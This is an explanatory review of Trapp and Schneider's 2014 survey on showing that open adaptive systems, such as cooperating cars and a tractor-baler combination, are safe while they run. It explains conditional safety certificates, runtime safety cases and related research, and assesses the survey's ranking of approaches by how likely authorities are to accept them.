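# Trapp and Schneider's 2014 survey on the safety assurance of open adaptive systems

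## The problem the survey set out to solve

*Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems – A Survey* (2014) is a 40-page book chapter by Mario Trapp and Daniel Schneider, researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (Fraunhofer IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany. It covers how to show that machines are safe when they connect to one another during operation and change their own behaviour to suit the circumstances. Safety engineers normally show that a product is safe before it goes on sale. Trapp and Schneider considered what it would take to have the machine do part of this work while running, and reviewed the research then available to see how much of it would help.

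The survey is a chapter in *Models@run.time* (2014), edited by Bencomo, France and colleagues and published as volume 8378 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science. According to their preface, the book came out of a seminar held in November and December 2011 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. The seminar's web page, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Models@run.time* (2011), lists both Trapp and Schneider as participants. The book contains four research roadmaps, which participants wrote over the following two years, and seven research papers, the last of which is the survey. All of them went through peer review.

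Trapp and Schneider last visited the web pages they cite in June 2012, and the newest item in their bibliography, an article of their own, dates from July 2013. The "state of the art" in their 2014 chapter is therefore mostly that of about 2012. They picked what they considered a representative set of the research on adaptive systems and did not try to cover all of it.

### Open adaptive systems

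Trapp and Schneider call a system open if it connects to other systems during operation, and adaptive if it changes itself to fit its context. Their examples of open adaptive systems are cars that communicate with each other, operating rooms whose medical devices work together once plugged in, and autonomous mobile machines that cooperate. Industry more often uses the looser term "cyber-physical systems".

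Trapp (2015) expands on the car example in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, his habilitation thesis (the second thesis by which German academics qualify for a professorship). Cars approaching a crossroads connect to each other and together run a crossroads assistant, a function that none of them could provide alone. They jointly execute one distributed algorithm rather than only exchanging data, so what each car does depends on the others. The engineers who built any one of these cars cannot know which others will turn up or what those others can do, so the car has to adjust by itself to whatever its engineers could not foresee. Trapp calls this adaptivity and distinguishes it from adaptability, which only means that a person can easily modify the system. No car is in charge, and none knows the whole arrangement well enough to check it on behalf of the others.

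Developers of safety-critical products have avoided adaptive techniques, and safety standards discourage their use. Trapp and Schneider cite IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, as one of many that prohibit dynamic reconfiguration or self-healing. Trapp adds that it also prohibits using artificial intelligence to correct faults. Researchers on adaptive systems had mostly treated safety as one quality among many. The survey addresses both groups, which had little contact with each other.

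### From hazard to certificate

Trapp and Schneider take their safety vocabulary from ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles. It defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The procedure for achieving safety differs in detail between industries but follows much the same order in all of them.

Safety assurance begins with the hazard analysis and risk assessment, at the latest when the system's requirements exist. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and for cars it must be observable at the level of the whole vehicle. Trapp gives the example of an electric car with a separate motor for each rear wheel. If the two motors deliver different torques, the car may turn when the driver does not want it to. An engineer who examined each motor on its own would probably miss this, which is one reason hazard analysis takes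 imagination as well as method. A hazard usually does harm only when it coincides with a particular situation and mode of operation; an unwanted turn is worse on a fast bend than in a car park. Engineers call that coincidence a hazardous event and rate the risk of each one. Under ISO 26262, they consider how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver or someone else could still control it.

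Engineers use the ratings to derive the safety goals, which are the top-level safety requirements. Each goal has a functional part, which is what the system must or must not do, and an integrity level, which determines how rigorously the engineers must implement and verify it. For cars, the levels run from A to D, with D for the highest risks. In the example, the functional part might be that the motors must never turn the car against the driver's intention.

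Then the engineers look for causes. A fault tree analysis traces a hazard back to the combinations of faults that could produce it, while a failure modes and effects analysis traces a component's possible failure forward to its consequences. The safety manager uses the results to write a safety concept, which specifies the countermeasures and assigns them to parts of the architecture. Some countermeasures, such as coding rules, prevent faults. Others find and remove faults during development, or detect and handle errors while the system runs. The safety concept becomes more detailed as the design does.

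The last step is the safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The most important evidence is test results and safety analyses. An assessor examines the safety case and, if it is convincing, issues a certificate that includes any limits on use the argument depends on. Trapp notes that the car industry tends to avoid the word "certificate" because it suggests an official certification body, but the industry still needs a final document of this kind.

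### Why the procedure breaks down

A certificate normally holds for one configuration of a system, so any change means certifying the system again. Trapp and Schneider illustrate the cost with figures from avionics, where verification and certification account for 60 to 70 per cent of overall development costs, and recertification after even a small change can cost as much as the original certification or more. Taken at face value, these figures imply that one modification could cost more than half as much as developing the system did.

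Trapp and Schneider give no reference for the 60 to 70 per cent, but they take the claim about recertification from *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (2007). Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues wrote that paper for a consortium of aerospace companies and relied on analysis inside those companies. They are slightly more careful than Trapp and Schneider, saying that recertification approaches or exceeds the initial cost "for many changes". They also give the reason, which is more useful than the figure. For all but the most trivial changes, the cost depends on the size and complexity of the whole system, when it ought to depend on the size and complexity of the change.

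All this concerns aircraft that people modify deliberately, with months to plan the work. Open adaptive systems face a more basic difficulty, which cheaper certification would not remove. Trapp explains it by comparing what such a system does in operation with what engineers do during development. Connecting two systems amounts to integrating components, the stage at which many problems first appear even though every component worked on its own. An adaptation that goes beyond switching between known configurations amounts to a modification. After a modification, engineers would have to analyse its impact and verify the changed parts again, or even the entire system. Both tasks currently need a good deal of human judgement, and nobody is there to provide it in operation. The cars at the crossroads connect without a safety expert present, so the systems themselves have to determine whether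 they are safe together.

Trapp thinks this matters to the public as well as to engineers, since people trust a product partly because they know an expert has checked it. He sets the problem of public trust aside as non-technical.

The standards require a complete specification that determines every interaction between hardware and software and covers every mode of operation, including those of all collaborating systems. Nobody can meet that requirement when the collaborators are unknown. Schneider later wrote in *Safety in Open Systems* that the established methods assume that "systems and contexts are completely known". Ten years after the survey, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, still counted safety assurance among the important engineering challenges to overcome before cooperating and automated systems could reach their potential.

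### Modular certification and models at runtime

Modular certification is the existing idea that comes closest to what open systems need. Engineers assess each component separately, and an integrator then combines the results. In the approach Fenn and colleagues describe, software element A guarantees a certain property provided that its surroundings meet a certain demand, which they call a "dependency". If that guarantee satisfies one of element B's demands, the integrator can link the two. The links form a chain, and when a component changes, only the affected links need new work. Their consortium tried this on the software of an aircraft's mission computer, building a modular safety case in parallel with the conventional one to keep the risk to the real project low.

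In his slides *Compositional Certification*, the SRI computer scientist John Rushby reports that no stringent certification regime he knows of endorses the approach. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, with some weak mechanisms for components. Rushby attributes this to interactions between components, which certifiers currently deal with by examining the whole system and the inside of every part. Trapp and Schneider accept that safe components do not necessarily make a safe system. They also observe that most work on modular certification actually concerns modular safety cases, which a human expert still has to combine and judge during development.

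Models at runtime come from the other research community. A model is a simplified description of a system, such as its components and the connections between them. Engineers ordinarily use models to design and verify software. With a model at runtime, the running system keeps the model up to date and uses it to reason about itself. In the opening chapter of the volume edited by Bencomo and colleagues, Trapp and four co-authors explain why a model is better for this than the program's own code. Questions about the behaviour of arbitrary code are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. A model leaves out details that don't matter for its purpose, so the questions become manageable and the system can predict some effects of a change. This works only if the model stays faithful to what the software does.

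Safety engineers also make models, such as safety cases and machine-readable certificates. An earlier paper, *Runtime safety models in open systems of systems*, had sketched how a running system might include such models. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2014), which Schneider co-wrote and which appeared in the same volume as the survey, also argued that self-adaptation may shift some assurance tasks into operation. Trapp and Schneider hoped that explicit models would make adaptation traceable and to some degree predictable, as safety assessors want. They also recognized that the machinery that maintains and evaluates the models makes the system more complex, and that engineers have to show that this machinery is safe as well.

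### Two alternatives

Trapp and Schneider considered two other ways out, both of which would spare the system from reasoning about its own safety.

One is the safety bag, a separate monitor that detects dangerous behaviour and triggers a countermeasure. If the monitor caught every dangerous failure, including those caused by an adaptation, nobody would need to assure the adaptation itself. Trapp and Schneider briefly dismiss this as a general solution because, in practice, the effectiveness of such approaches "is still very limited", but they give neither data nor a reference for that judgement. A possible reason is that a monitor needs a rule for what counts as dangerous, and at the crossroads that depends on cars whose behaviour its designers have never seen. Choosing a countermeasure is also difficult. Trapp says that many systems need only reach a safe state, in the simplest case by switching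 off, but a car that switches off in the middle of a crossroads is hardly safe. The survey later returns to the safety bag as protection for a single module, assuming that the bag can detect and handle every safety-related failure of that module.

The other option is to predict and analyse every possible adaptation during development. Trapp and Schneider grant that this is generally possible for a closed adaptive system, one whose parts the engineers know beforehand, though it can be very laborious. They cite a method by Holger Giese and Matthias Tichy that analyses the hazards of every configuration such a system can reach. They worry about the number of configurations. Ten modules with four settings each allow about a million combinations, and twenty allow about a trillion. Developers can reduce the number by restricting how the system may adapt, and better tools may make it possible to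 analyse more configurations.

Openness is the harder objection because more computing power cannot resolve it. An open system's structure depends on what connects to it, and an analysis does not cover a car that goes on sale three years later. Trapp and Schneider therefore concluded that some assurance of such systems has to happen in operation, though experts should still do as much as they can beforehand. They remark that existing standards would rule out dynamic adaptation altogether, so they did not use those standards to decide what is allowed. Instead, they went back to the conventional lifecycle and considered which of its products a system could carry with it and use on its own, which gave them the survey's four classes.

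## The four kinds of safety model a system could use in operation

Trapp and Schneider went through the conventional safety procedure in reverse order. They first imagined a system that carries only its certificate into operation, then added the safety case behind the certificate, then the tests behind the safety case, and finally the hazard analysis. At each step, the system takes over more of the work that safety experts used to do.

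Trapp and Schneider began with certificates, the last step in safety assurance, because a machine needs the least judgement to handle them. Trapp explains that a certificate summarises the results of a creative process, so a machine can interpret it without repeating the process. The four kinds of model also build on one another: a system that changes its safety goals needs new tests, a new argument that uses the test results, and a new certificate to present to other systems.

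The number of classes varies between publications. Trapp's thesis has a fifth, for systems that repeat safety analyses such as fault trees after a change. In their 2018 article *B-space*, Schneider and Trapp name only three and treat changeable tests as an extension of the safety case.

### From the certificate back to the hazards

Trapp and Schneider define safety certificates at runtime as modular certificates that a system can interpret, combine and adapt in operation, so that they reflect how safe it currently is. A certificate lists which safety requirements the system fulfils and at which integrity level, but not how the engineers achieved this. Experts still assess each system during development, but they have to make assumptions about its future partners. They might assume that another system will deal with a certain failure of a signal, that the number of systems taking part will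 be limited, or that the communication link is good enough. The systems check these assumptions when they connect. Trapp and Schneider want certificates to contain alternatives, because two machines from different companies would hardly ever match if every certificate were all or nothing.

Unlike a model of the first class, a safety case at runtime also contains the argument, so the system can determine why a guarantee holds and whether a change undermines it. Engineers attach conditions to each piece of evidence, and the system checks whether those conditions still hold. If they don't, it can look for another argument that uses only the remaining evidence, perhaps one that supports a weaker guarantee, or it can repeat the check that produced the evidence. If the check passes, the new result replaces the old one. If it fails and no other argument is available, the system has to treat the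 safety goal as unmet. Trapp and Schneider limit this class to checks that engineers defined during development, and they assume that the system's requirements and interface stay the same.

Today's safety cases are not ready for use in operation because, even when engineers draw the argument as a diagram, its meaning is in ordinary sentences, which Trapp says a running system can hardly interpret. He proposes a modest first version in which engineers put several lines of argument into the model and write executable checks for the evidence where they can. After adapting, the system runs the checks and returns to its previous safe state if the evidence no longer holds.

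With a verification model at runtime, the system can change its tests and pass criteria or create new ones. It needs to do this when it has changed so much that the old tests no longer produce the right evidence. Trapp and Schneider would also like the system to locate the faults it finds and isolate or remove them, though they admit that this is difficult even for developers at design time. Trapp adds that engineers have to show that their test tools give correct results, and they would have to show the same for a system that tests itself. He thinks this is sometimes harder than proving that the system is safe.

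The models described so far leave the safety goals fixed. In hazard analysis at runtime, the system identifies new hazards, reassesses known ones and changes the goals accordingly. Changing a goal may invalidate the whole argument that supported it, and a new goal has no supporting argument yet. The system then has to redo the rest of the safety procedure without an engineer.

Priesterjahn and colleagues proposed a method for a system to calculate, before it reconfigures itself, how probable the hazards would be afterwards and how much damage they could do. Trapp does not accept this as a full example of this class, because the system uses the hazard model but doesn't revise it when its requirements change.

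### How a conditional safety certificate works

Trapp and Schneider had already developed their own form of safety certificate at runtime, the conditional safety certificate (ConSert), for systems that connect to one another. Rushby had earlier suggested using safety contracts to monitor a system in operation, but Schneider and colleagues point out that his proposal concerned single systems.

Those systems first need a common vocabulary. In farming, the ISOBUS standard specifies how a tractor communicates with an implement, the machine it pulls or carries. Engineers can take each service one machine provides to another, such as a command to accelerate, and work out how it might fail. The command could have the wrong value, arrive too early or too late, not arrive at all, or arrive when it wasn't wanted. They then turn each possible failure into a safety property. In one of Trapp's examples,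 the commanded acceleration must stay within 0.5 metres per second squared of the intended value.

A guarantee specifies a service, its safety properties and an integrity level. A demand has the same form, so the machines can compare the two with a simple matching procedure. The tractor might demand that the implement prevent excessive acceleration commands, and might refuse it access to the accelerator unless it guarantees this at the required level.

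Matching guarantees to demands is not enough. Two sensors meant to back each other up may each satisfy their own certificate but depend on the same power supply, so one fault would disable both. ConSerts therefore include runtime evidence, the yes-or-no result of a check made in operation. To check independence, each machine lists what its service depends on and requests the same information from its suppliers, which do likewise. The check fails if the lists for the two services share an entry. Other checks concern a single machine, for instance whether one of its protective functions still works. Trapp requires engineers to certify each check to the integrity level of the guarantees it supports.

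A Boolean function, which has only true and false as inputs and output, links all this together. For a guarantee that depends on *k* demands and pieces of evidence, it has the form

f: {true, false}ᵏ → {true, false}.

Trapp gives part of a ConSert for a round baler, an implement that gathers cut crop and rolls it into bales. Written out, the condition for its best guarantee is roughly:

best guarantee = invariant AND [(steering demands AND speed demands AND power demands AND standstill evidence) OR another option]

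The standstill evidence shows that the function preventing operation at a standstill still works. Every guarantee depends on the invariant except the default one, which always holds. Here, the invariant requires that both machines comply with ISOBUS, that the baler has passed a self-check, and that the two machines are functionally compatible.

ConSerts, as Trapp describes them, use only AND and OR, although he says engineers could add other functions. Under this restriction, if a failed check changes an input from true to false, the machine can lose a guarantee but never gain one.

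Evaluation begins with the systems that need no services from others. Each checks its invariant and then its possible guarantees, from best to worst. It passes the first guarantee that holds, or the default guarantee if none does, to the systems that use its service. Those systems can then check their own demands, and the process continues up to the application that started it. The application compares the result with its safety requirements and accepts or rejects the combination. The systems repeat the evaluation when their composition or configuration changes. If they lose a guarantee during operation, they can restrict what they do or switch to a safe state.

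Evaluating ConSerts in operation takes little computing power. In a 2013 journal article, Schneider and Trapp showed how to convert them into models that a running system can evaluate. For small microcontrollers, they use binary decision diagrams, which reduce each condition to a compact series of yes-or-no branches. Experts still have to do the difficult work of assessing every variant in the certificate before the machine goes on sale.

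In the survey's classification, ConSerts belong to the first class but have elements of the second, because they use runtime evidence, which the system obtains in operation. They are still certificates because the system doesn't have the argument that explains why the evidence matters.

### The tractor and the baler

In the 2018 article, the baler uses a function called Tractor Implement Management, which lets an implement control the tractor's speed, steering and other functions. A scanner on the front of the tractor measures the row of cut crop, and the baler uses the measurements to drive the tractor along the row. When the bale reaches a preset size, the tractor stops and the baler ejects it. The operator then starts the process again.

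According to Schneider and Trapp, the products on the market at the time worked only for particular pairs of tractor and implement, which their manufacturers had analysed together. Analysing every pair soon becomes expensive. Fifty tractor models and forty baler models make 2,000 pairs but would need only ninety conditional certificates, one for each model. Scanners and terminals from other companies would add further combinations.

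For the example, Schneider and Trapp assume the manufacturers have agreed that the implement's manufacturer is responsible for the whole combination. That manufacturer's engineers start with an ordinary hazard analysis. One hazard is that the tractor accelerates by itself from a standstill, so they require that this must not happen. They then determine the integrity level, expressed as an agricultural performance level (AgPL), from ISO 25119, the safety standard for agricultural machinery.

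The required performance level depends on where the farmer is working. Schneider and Trapp rate the possible injury as life-threatening and the situation as uncontrollable. Near a residential area, they assume bystanders are exposed for 1 to 10 per cent of the operating time, so they assign the requirement AgPL d. Elsewhere the exposure might be 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the less strict AgPL c is sufficient. A conventional design would have to assume the worst case everywhere, but a ConSert can include the location as runtime evidence, which the machine obtains from GPS and a map that marks the different areas.

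The engineers define three levels of guarantee:

- The high-integrity guarantee allows full automation. It includes AgPL d against self-acceleration from a standstill, although the baling service as a whole needs only AgPL b.
- The medium-integrity guarantee allows full automation only in certain areas, or restricted automation.
- The default guarantee is always available but allows very little. The baler might be unable to steer the tractor or start it from a standstill.

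When the farmer connects the machines, they evaluate their certificates and the terminal in the cab displays the result. They have time to do this because the tractor isn't working yet, whereas cars approaching a crossroads would not have time. If the tractor and scanner can meet the demands for only the medium guarantee, the farmer can still use full automation in a remote field but not beside a playground.

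The weak point is the map. If it wrongly marks the playground as a remote field, the machine will operate with AgPL c protection among people for whom the engineers required AgPL d. Schneider and Trapp recognize that the location check must itself be safe, but they assume that this is possible. The example is therefore good evidence that the logic works, but weaker evidence that a manufacturer could get the machine approved. In an earlier paper with the same example (*WAP*, 2021, first presented at a conference in 2015), Schneider, Trapp and colleagues also conceded that ConSerts were not yet mature enough for all the uses they envisaged.

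### Known and unknown unknowns

Trapp and Schneider classify adaptations by how much the engineers foresaw. A "known unknown" is a situation the engineers anticipated without knowing whether or when it would arise. They call everything else an "unknown unknown" and divide it into two kinds. In the first, the system has to change its design in an unanticipated way but its requirements stay the same. In the second, the requirements change as well.

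Everything in the baler example so far is a known unknown. The engineers did not know whether the farmer would own a scanner or live near a playground, but they considered both possibilities and wrote suitable variants. Certificates can cover only this kind of adaptation, because in an unforeseen situation the system would need the argument behind the certificate to check whether the certificate still held. Even for known unknowns, there may be too many configurations to write a variant for each, and Trapp and Schneider would then use a safety case at runtime.

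Schneider and Trapp do not apply the baler example to the other classes, so this extension of it is hypothetical. Suppose the farmer hitches a bale wrapper behind the baler. The safety case includes a braking test that is valid up to a certain total weight, and the wrapper takes the machines over that limit. If they had only a certificate, with no variant for this case, they would fall back on the default guarantee. With the safety case, the baler can identify the braking test as the evidence that no longer applies. It has the tractor repeat the test in an empty part of the field, using the engineers' instructions and pass criterion. If the tractor takes too long to stop, the baler looks for an argument that supports a lower speed.

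Suppose the baler's software develops a new way of slowing down on hills, reducing speed long before the bale is full. This is an unanticipated design change. The requirement that the tractor stop when it should is unchanged, but a braking test on level ground reveals little about the new behaviour. A verification model at runtime would let the baler devise a test on a slope and decide which stopping distance is acceptable. An unsuitable test could be worse than none, because the tractor would pass it and keep operating.

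Trapp and Schneider allow that a safety case at runtime may be enough for some unanticipated design changes, depending on how extensive they are. That is reasonable if the old tests exercise whatever has changed. Trapp's proposal to repeat the checks and undo the adaptation if they fail has the same limitation, because it protects people only from faults that the engineers' tests can detect.

Finally, suppose the machines begin delivering finished bales to the farmyard by themselves, along a lane that cyclists use. The original hazard analysis didn't cover this, so the baler would have to do hazard analysis at runtime. It would have to recognize that the tractor could hit a cyclist, estimate how often they would meet and how badly the cyclist could be hurt, and set a new safety goal. Then it would need an argument and tests for that goal.

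By the survey's criterion, a machine that selects from risk ratings prepared by experts has not performed a hazard analysis. When the baler used its map, the required integrity level also changed, but engineers had already rated the risk in both kinds of area, and the machine only had to find out which one it was in. Schneider and Trapp blur this distinction in the 2018 article, where they describe relaxing some safety requirements on flat, dry ground as shifting "aspects of the hazard and risk analysis to runtime".

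### Combining the classes

A real system could use different classes for different modules. Trapp and Schneider propose a modular framework in which every module's interface has a safety certificate at runtime, whatever is behind it. A module can be anything from a complete machine to a single piece of software. If it adapts only in anticipated ways, the certificate may be all it needs. A module that adapts more freely can also have a safety case at runtime, which updates the certificate. The most demanding classes are reserved for the few modules that need them, and engineers should keep those modules small.

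The baler could then have a safety case for its braking control while the tractor and scanner had only certificates, and the tractor's manufacturer would not need to know this. Trapp compares this to information hiding, the software engineering practice of letting other components use a module without knowing how it works inside. The tractor would also treat a guarantee the same way whether an expert had assessed it last year or the baler had derived it a minute ago, so the integrity level in the certificate would have to account for that difference.

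Separate machines are usually independent enough to combine at the level of certificates. But software modules on one processor share its memory and computing time, so one can interfere with another even if their guarantees and demands match. For such modules, Trapp and Schneider suggest adding a safety case at runtime for the combination.

The framework also allows older methods, such as a safety bag around a highly adaptive module. Trapp states that any method of assurance will fit, as long as the module can present a valid certificate to the other modules.

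## How far to go: acceptance, missing research and the roadmap

The modular framework lets a manufacturer use different kinds of safety model in one machine, but someone still has to decide how much of the safety work each module should do itself. Trapp and Schneider treat this as a trade-off between acceptance, the probability that safety authorities and legislators will allow an approach, and flexibility, the range of adaptations it can cover, from switching between foreseen configurations to changing the system's requirements.

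### The argument from acceptance

Trapp and Schneider assume that authorities are less willing to accept an approach if it is more complex or gives the system more responsibility or intelligence. They add that all three grow with each step of safety assurance that moves into operation. They think safety certificates at runtime have the best chance of acceptance, because these move only the last step. Hazard analysis at runtime moves every step, and they call its acceptance "quite improbable".

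The assumption about responsibility fits the standards of the time, which prohibited or discouraged dynamic reconfiguration. But a ban on all reconfiguration doesn't indicate which of four ways of assuring it an authority would prefer. The assumption about complexity has a practical basis, because engineers must verify the machinery that evaluates the models as well as the system itself. Complexity grows with each step almost by definition, because each kind of model needs the ones before it.

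The survey is weakest in its evidence about authorities. Trapp and Schneider admit that nobody had practical experience with these approaches and call their ranking a qualitative estimate. They write that acceptance is "inversely proportional" to responsibility, but they measure neither, so the phrase can only mean that one falls as the other rises. They also rank first the kind of model they had built themselves, the ConSert. People who believe in simple certificates are likely to develop them, so this doesn't make the ranking wrong, but it is a reason to want independent support. They report that companies had applied ConSerts successfully in several industrial applications, but they mention no authority that had considered one.

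Rushby (2007), however, argued in *Just-in-Time Certification* that analysis in operation could be more credible than analysis at design time. Engineers at design time have to anticipate every state the system might reach, while analysis in operation need cover only the states the system can reach from its current one, and perhaps only a short way ahead. Cheng and colleagues, who include Schneider, similarly argue that many quantities engineers can only estimate during development, such as network delay, are known once the system is running, so there are fewer states to check.

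Both papers cast doubt on the idea that safety work always gets harder when it moves into operation, although neither is a reply to the survey's ranking. The doubt applies only to calculations. Having fewer states to check makes a formal analysis easier, but it doesn't help a baler detect that cyclists use the lane. Rushby would move only automated calculations into operation, not human judgements.

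Priesterjahn, Heinzemann and colleagues (2012) object in *Runtime Safety Analysis for Safe Reconfiguration* that a ConSert can only react to the system's current properties, whereas their own method looks several changes ahead. This limitation is serious for vehicles that reconfigure while moving, but it matters less for the baler, which evaluates its certificate before work begins.

The ranking also compares approaches that do different jobs, a problem none of these critics raises. A certificate cannot cover adaptation that nobody foresaw, so it is not a more acceptable way of assuring a machine that has to adapt in such ways. The argument therefore supports building machines that adapt less, which is sensible advice but gives up some of the benefits of adaptation. Certificates also keep the machine simple by leaving the complexity with the experts who write the variants, but an authority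 that had to review thousands of variants might not find the result simple.

Trapp and Schneider respond to the loss of flexibility in two ways. First, they let the safety models change, but only between variants that experts have prepared, because they expect acceptance to fall rapidly once a system can rewrite its models more freely. Second, they use the modular framework to confine the demanding kinds of model to a few small modules, so an authority has less unfamiliar material to examine. The authority might still reject a module that does its own hazard analysis, however small that module is.

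### What the two research communities had

Safety engineers had several ways of dividing a safety case into modules, all meant for people to use during development. With the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), they draw a safety argument as a tree, from safety goals through sub-goals to evidence. An extension of GSN divides the tree into modules, and each module's interface lists the goals, evidence and context it offers to other modules or needs from them. DECOS, a European project that ran from 2004 to 2007, separated the safety argument for a shared computing platform from the arguments for the applications on it. Suppliers provide an argument with each application, and the integrator combines these arguments and adds evidence about the platform.

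VerSaI, a method Trapp helped develop, came closer to something a machine could use. Engineers use a semi-formal language with a fixed set of elements to describe what an application demands of its platform and what the platform guarantees. A repository of expert strategies then helps the integrator write the missing part of the safety case. Trapp and Schneider thought that a system might one day extend its own safety argument in a similar way. But the method relies on applications all needing much the same things from a platform. Their needs from each other vary from case to case, so a fixed language for those is much harder to define.

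ISO 26262 also has a modular element. A supplier can develop a component for an unknown vehicle by assuming what the safety requirements will be, and the vehicle's developer later compares those assumptions with the actual requirements. The standard has no method for choosing assumptions that are likely to match, and it is designed for people to make the comparison during development.

None of this work included a machine-readable certificate. Trapp and Schneider suggest that safety engineers had little use for one because they see a certificate as a paper document issued at the end of an assessment. Modelling a certificate becomes worthwhile only when systems have to combine without an expert present.

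Researchers had built adaptive software that could check itself while running, but they had not connected it to safety engineering. A service-based system using QoSMOS keeps a probabilistic model of itself up to date and uses it to check whether it still meets its requirements for qualities such as reliability. AMOEBA-RT monitors adaptive software and checks its behaviour against requirements written in formal logic. Larger frameworks for adaptation offered weaker assurance. MADAM and MUSIC, two projects on mobile applications, calculated how useful each possible configuration would be and chose the best, but gave no firm guarantees. Trust4All relied on reputation and recommendations, which Trapp and Schneider did not think could support certification.

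The table condenses their findings.

| Kind of model | Safety engineering | Adaptive systems research | Main open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificate at runtime | No established approach, but modular certification is a sound basis | ConSerts | Formal notation, variability, a form machines can evaluate |
| Safety case at runtime | Modular safety cases for human readers; Rushby's concept of runtime certification | Separate methods for running predefined checks; risk check by Priesterjahn and colleagues | Formal notation, adaptable arguments, runtime evidence, combining the methods |
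| Verification model at runtime | Nothing | Nothing | No starting point |
| Hazard analysis at runtime | Nothing | Nothing | No starting point |

Trapp and Schneider count ConSerts, their own work, as adaptive systems research. Without it, the row for certificates would contain only preparatory methods, and the field would look even emptier.

The empty cells are also where the survey's method is weakest. Trapp and Schneider aimed only for a representative selection of research, and they gave no search terms or selection criteria. A representative selection is enough to describe the common kinds of research, but it cannot establish that a rare kind doesn't exist. Readers have to rely on Trapp and Schneider's knowledge of the field for that.

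Bencomo and colleagues used a different method in their 2018 review of research on models at runtime. They listed their sources, stated their inclusion criteria, and included 271 of the 3,635 papers they counted. They still found few papers on models of variability at runtime and called for more research on assurance. Their findings are consistent with the survey's, but they did not sort the papers by kind of safety model, so their review cannot confirm that the last two rows were empty.

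### Rushby's monitors

Rushby's idea of runtime certification began with the configuration data for the shared computers on an airliner, which can run to 50,000 lines. Many configurations are possible, but a particular system may configure itself only once, so testing is very difficult. Rushby proposed an automated check of the configuration against its requirements, run when the system loads, so that the check has to deal only with the configuration about to be installed.

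He extended this to software in operation. Suppose a function uses a critical resource and must follow a protocol to keep that resource in a consistent state. Engineers could verify beforehand that the function always follows the protocol, or they could generate a monitor from a model of the protocol to block any step that violates it.

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, considered what such monitors should look for. He proposed taking the properties from the assurance case, a safety case broadened to include other goals such as security. Engineers could write parts of it as theorems of the form

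A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

which means that the design S provably meets requirement R if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Writing the assumptions down makes it possible to monitor some of them. Other monitors could compare the software's behaviour with its behaviour in tests, or check safety properties directly.

In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while there was plenty in other tanks. The computer controlling the fuel transfer issued the right commands but could not transmit them. Rushby suggests that a monitor could have checked a simple rule, such as that the pumps must run at least once an hour. But he also describes a case where automatic detection made matters worse. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover control while the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. The software treated this roll rate as implausible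 and reset the system, and the pilots' displays went blank. A safety bag could fail in the same way if its designers had not anticipated the situation.

Rushby wanted monitors to supplement the work done before deployment, and he regarded certification as ultimately a human judgement. Trapp and Schneider considered classing his proposal as a verification model at runtime, but listed it under safety cases because they judged that the system would mainly run predefined checks. That classification fits Rushby's 2008 paper, in which people write the assurance case in advance.

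Trapp and Schneider's table entry "not considered" suits the 2007 paper less well. In that paper, Rushby imagines components that exchange models of their behaviour and safety needs, and he suggests that a system could generate monitors from those models while running. Such a system would create new checks, the defining feature of a verification model at runtime. Rushby did consider the idea, but he only sketched it, so Trapp and Schneider were right that safety engineers had no method of this kind.

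The gap in adaptive systems research did not last long either. Cheng and colleagues, in the same volume as the survey, mention Veritas, a technique that adapts test cases as a system reconfigures. It was published in 2014, later than anything the survey cites.

### A risk check for convoys

Priesterjahn and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a hazard by a number for the severity of the accident. In their example, two self-driving cars are to form a convoy. Each car has two speed sensors, and a fault in either sensor can make the car drive at the wrong speed. For the first car, which is empty, the hazard's probability is about 0.0001 and the severity is 1. For the second, which carries four passengers, the probability is about 0.001 and the severity is 4.

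In the convoy, the empty car also uses speed data from the other car, so a fault in any of the four sensors can affect it. The probability that it drives at the wrong speed becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0011.

Multiplying this by the higher severity gives a risk of 0.0044. The assumed limit is 0.0005, so the cars must not connect. Priesterjahn and colleagues print the combined probability and risk ten times too high, but the error doesn't affect the decision. More strangely, the car with passengers has a risk of 0.004, eight times the limit, before it connects to anything. Blocking the convoy doesn't reduce that risk, and Priesterjahn and colleagues don't discuss it.

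To decide during operation which changes to allow, one car collects the group's current structure, the rules for how each car may change, and models of how faults spread. It works out every structure the group could reach within a fixed number of changes and calculates the risk of each. The cars block any change that would lead to an unacceptable risk. They can't block some changes, such as the response to a broken component, so they block earlier changes that could lead to an unsafe structure.

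Trapp and Schneider describe this as applying hazard and risk analysis in operation, but they list it under safety cases without explaining why. The reason is probably the one Trapp gives in his thesis, that the system uses its hazard model but doesn't revise it. The cars recalculate the risk when their structure or the number of passengers changes, but Priesterjahn and colleagues state that the method works only for known hazards. The method could therefore provide evidence for a safety case, and Trapp and Schneider list it as a foundation for one rather than a finished example.

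Others used the term "hazard analysis at runtime" more loosely. Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier method by Priesterjahn and Tichy as applying hazard analysis techniques during runtime. By that usage, it already had a starting point in 2009, but no system could yet discover a hazard its engineers had missed.

Trapp and Schneider also raise a more practical objection, that a manufacturer would still need the rest of the safety procedure to get the cars certified. If engineers did that work beforehand, they would have to analyse the possible configurations, and the cars would lose some of their flexibility. The method also does not address some problems that arise only when systems combine, such as a single cause that disables several parts at once.

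### From open problems to a roadmap

Most of the open problems concerned connecting the two communities' work. Safety engineers needed to write their arguments in a formal notation that a machine could evaluate, instead of in sentences. The notation also had to allow for variants, because existing runtime checks supported only one fixed certificate, and a system that failed a check could not fall back on a weaker guarantee. Nobody was working on safety arguments that the system itself could adapt, and nobody had linked the results of runtime checks to a safety argument. Engineers could not simply combine the existing methods, because researchers had developed them separately. Trapp and Schneider still expected significant progress from combining existing work well, and they wanted researchers to agree first on a common framework that each method could fit into.

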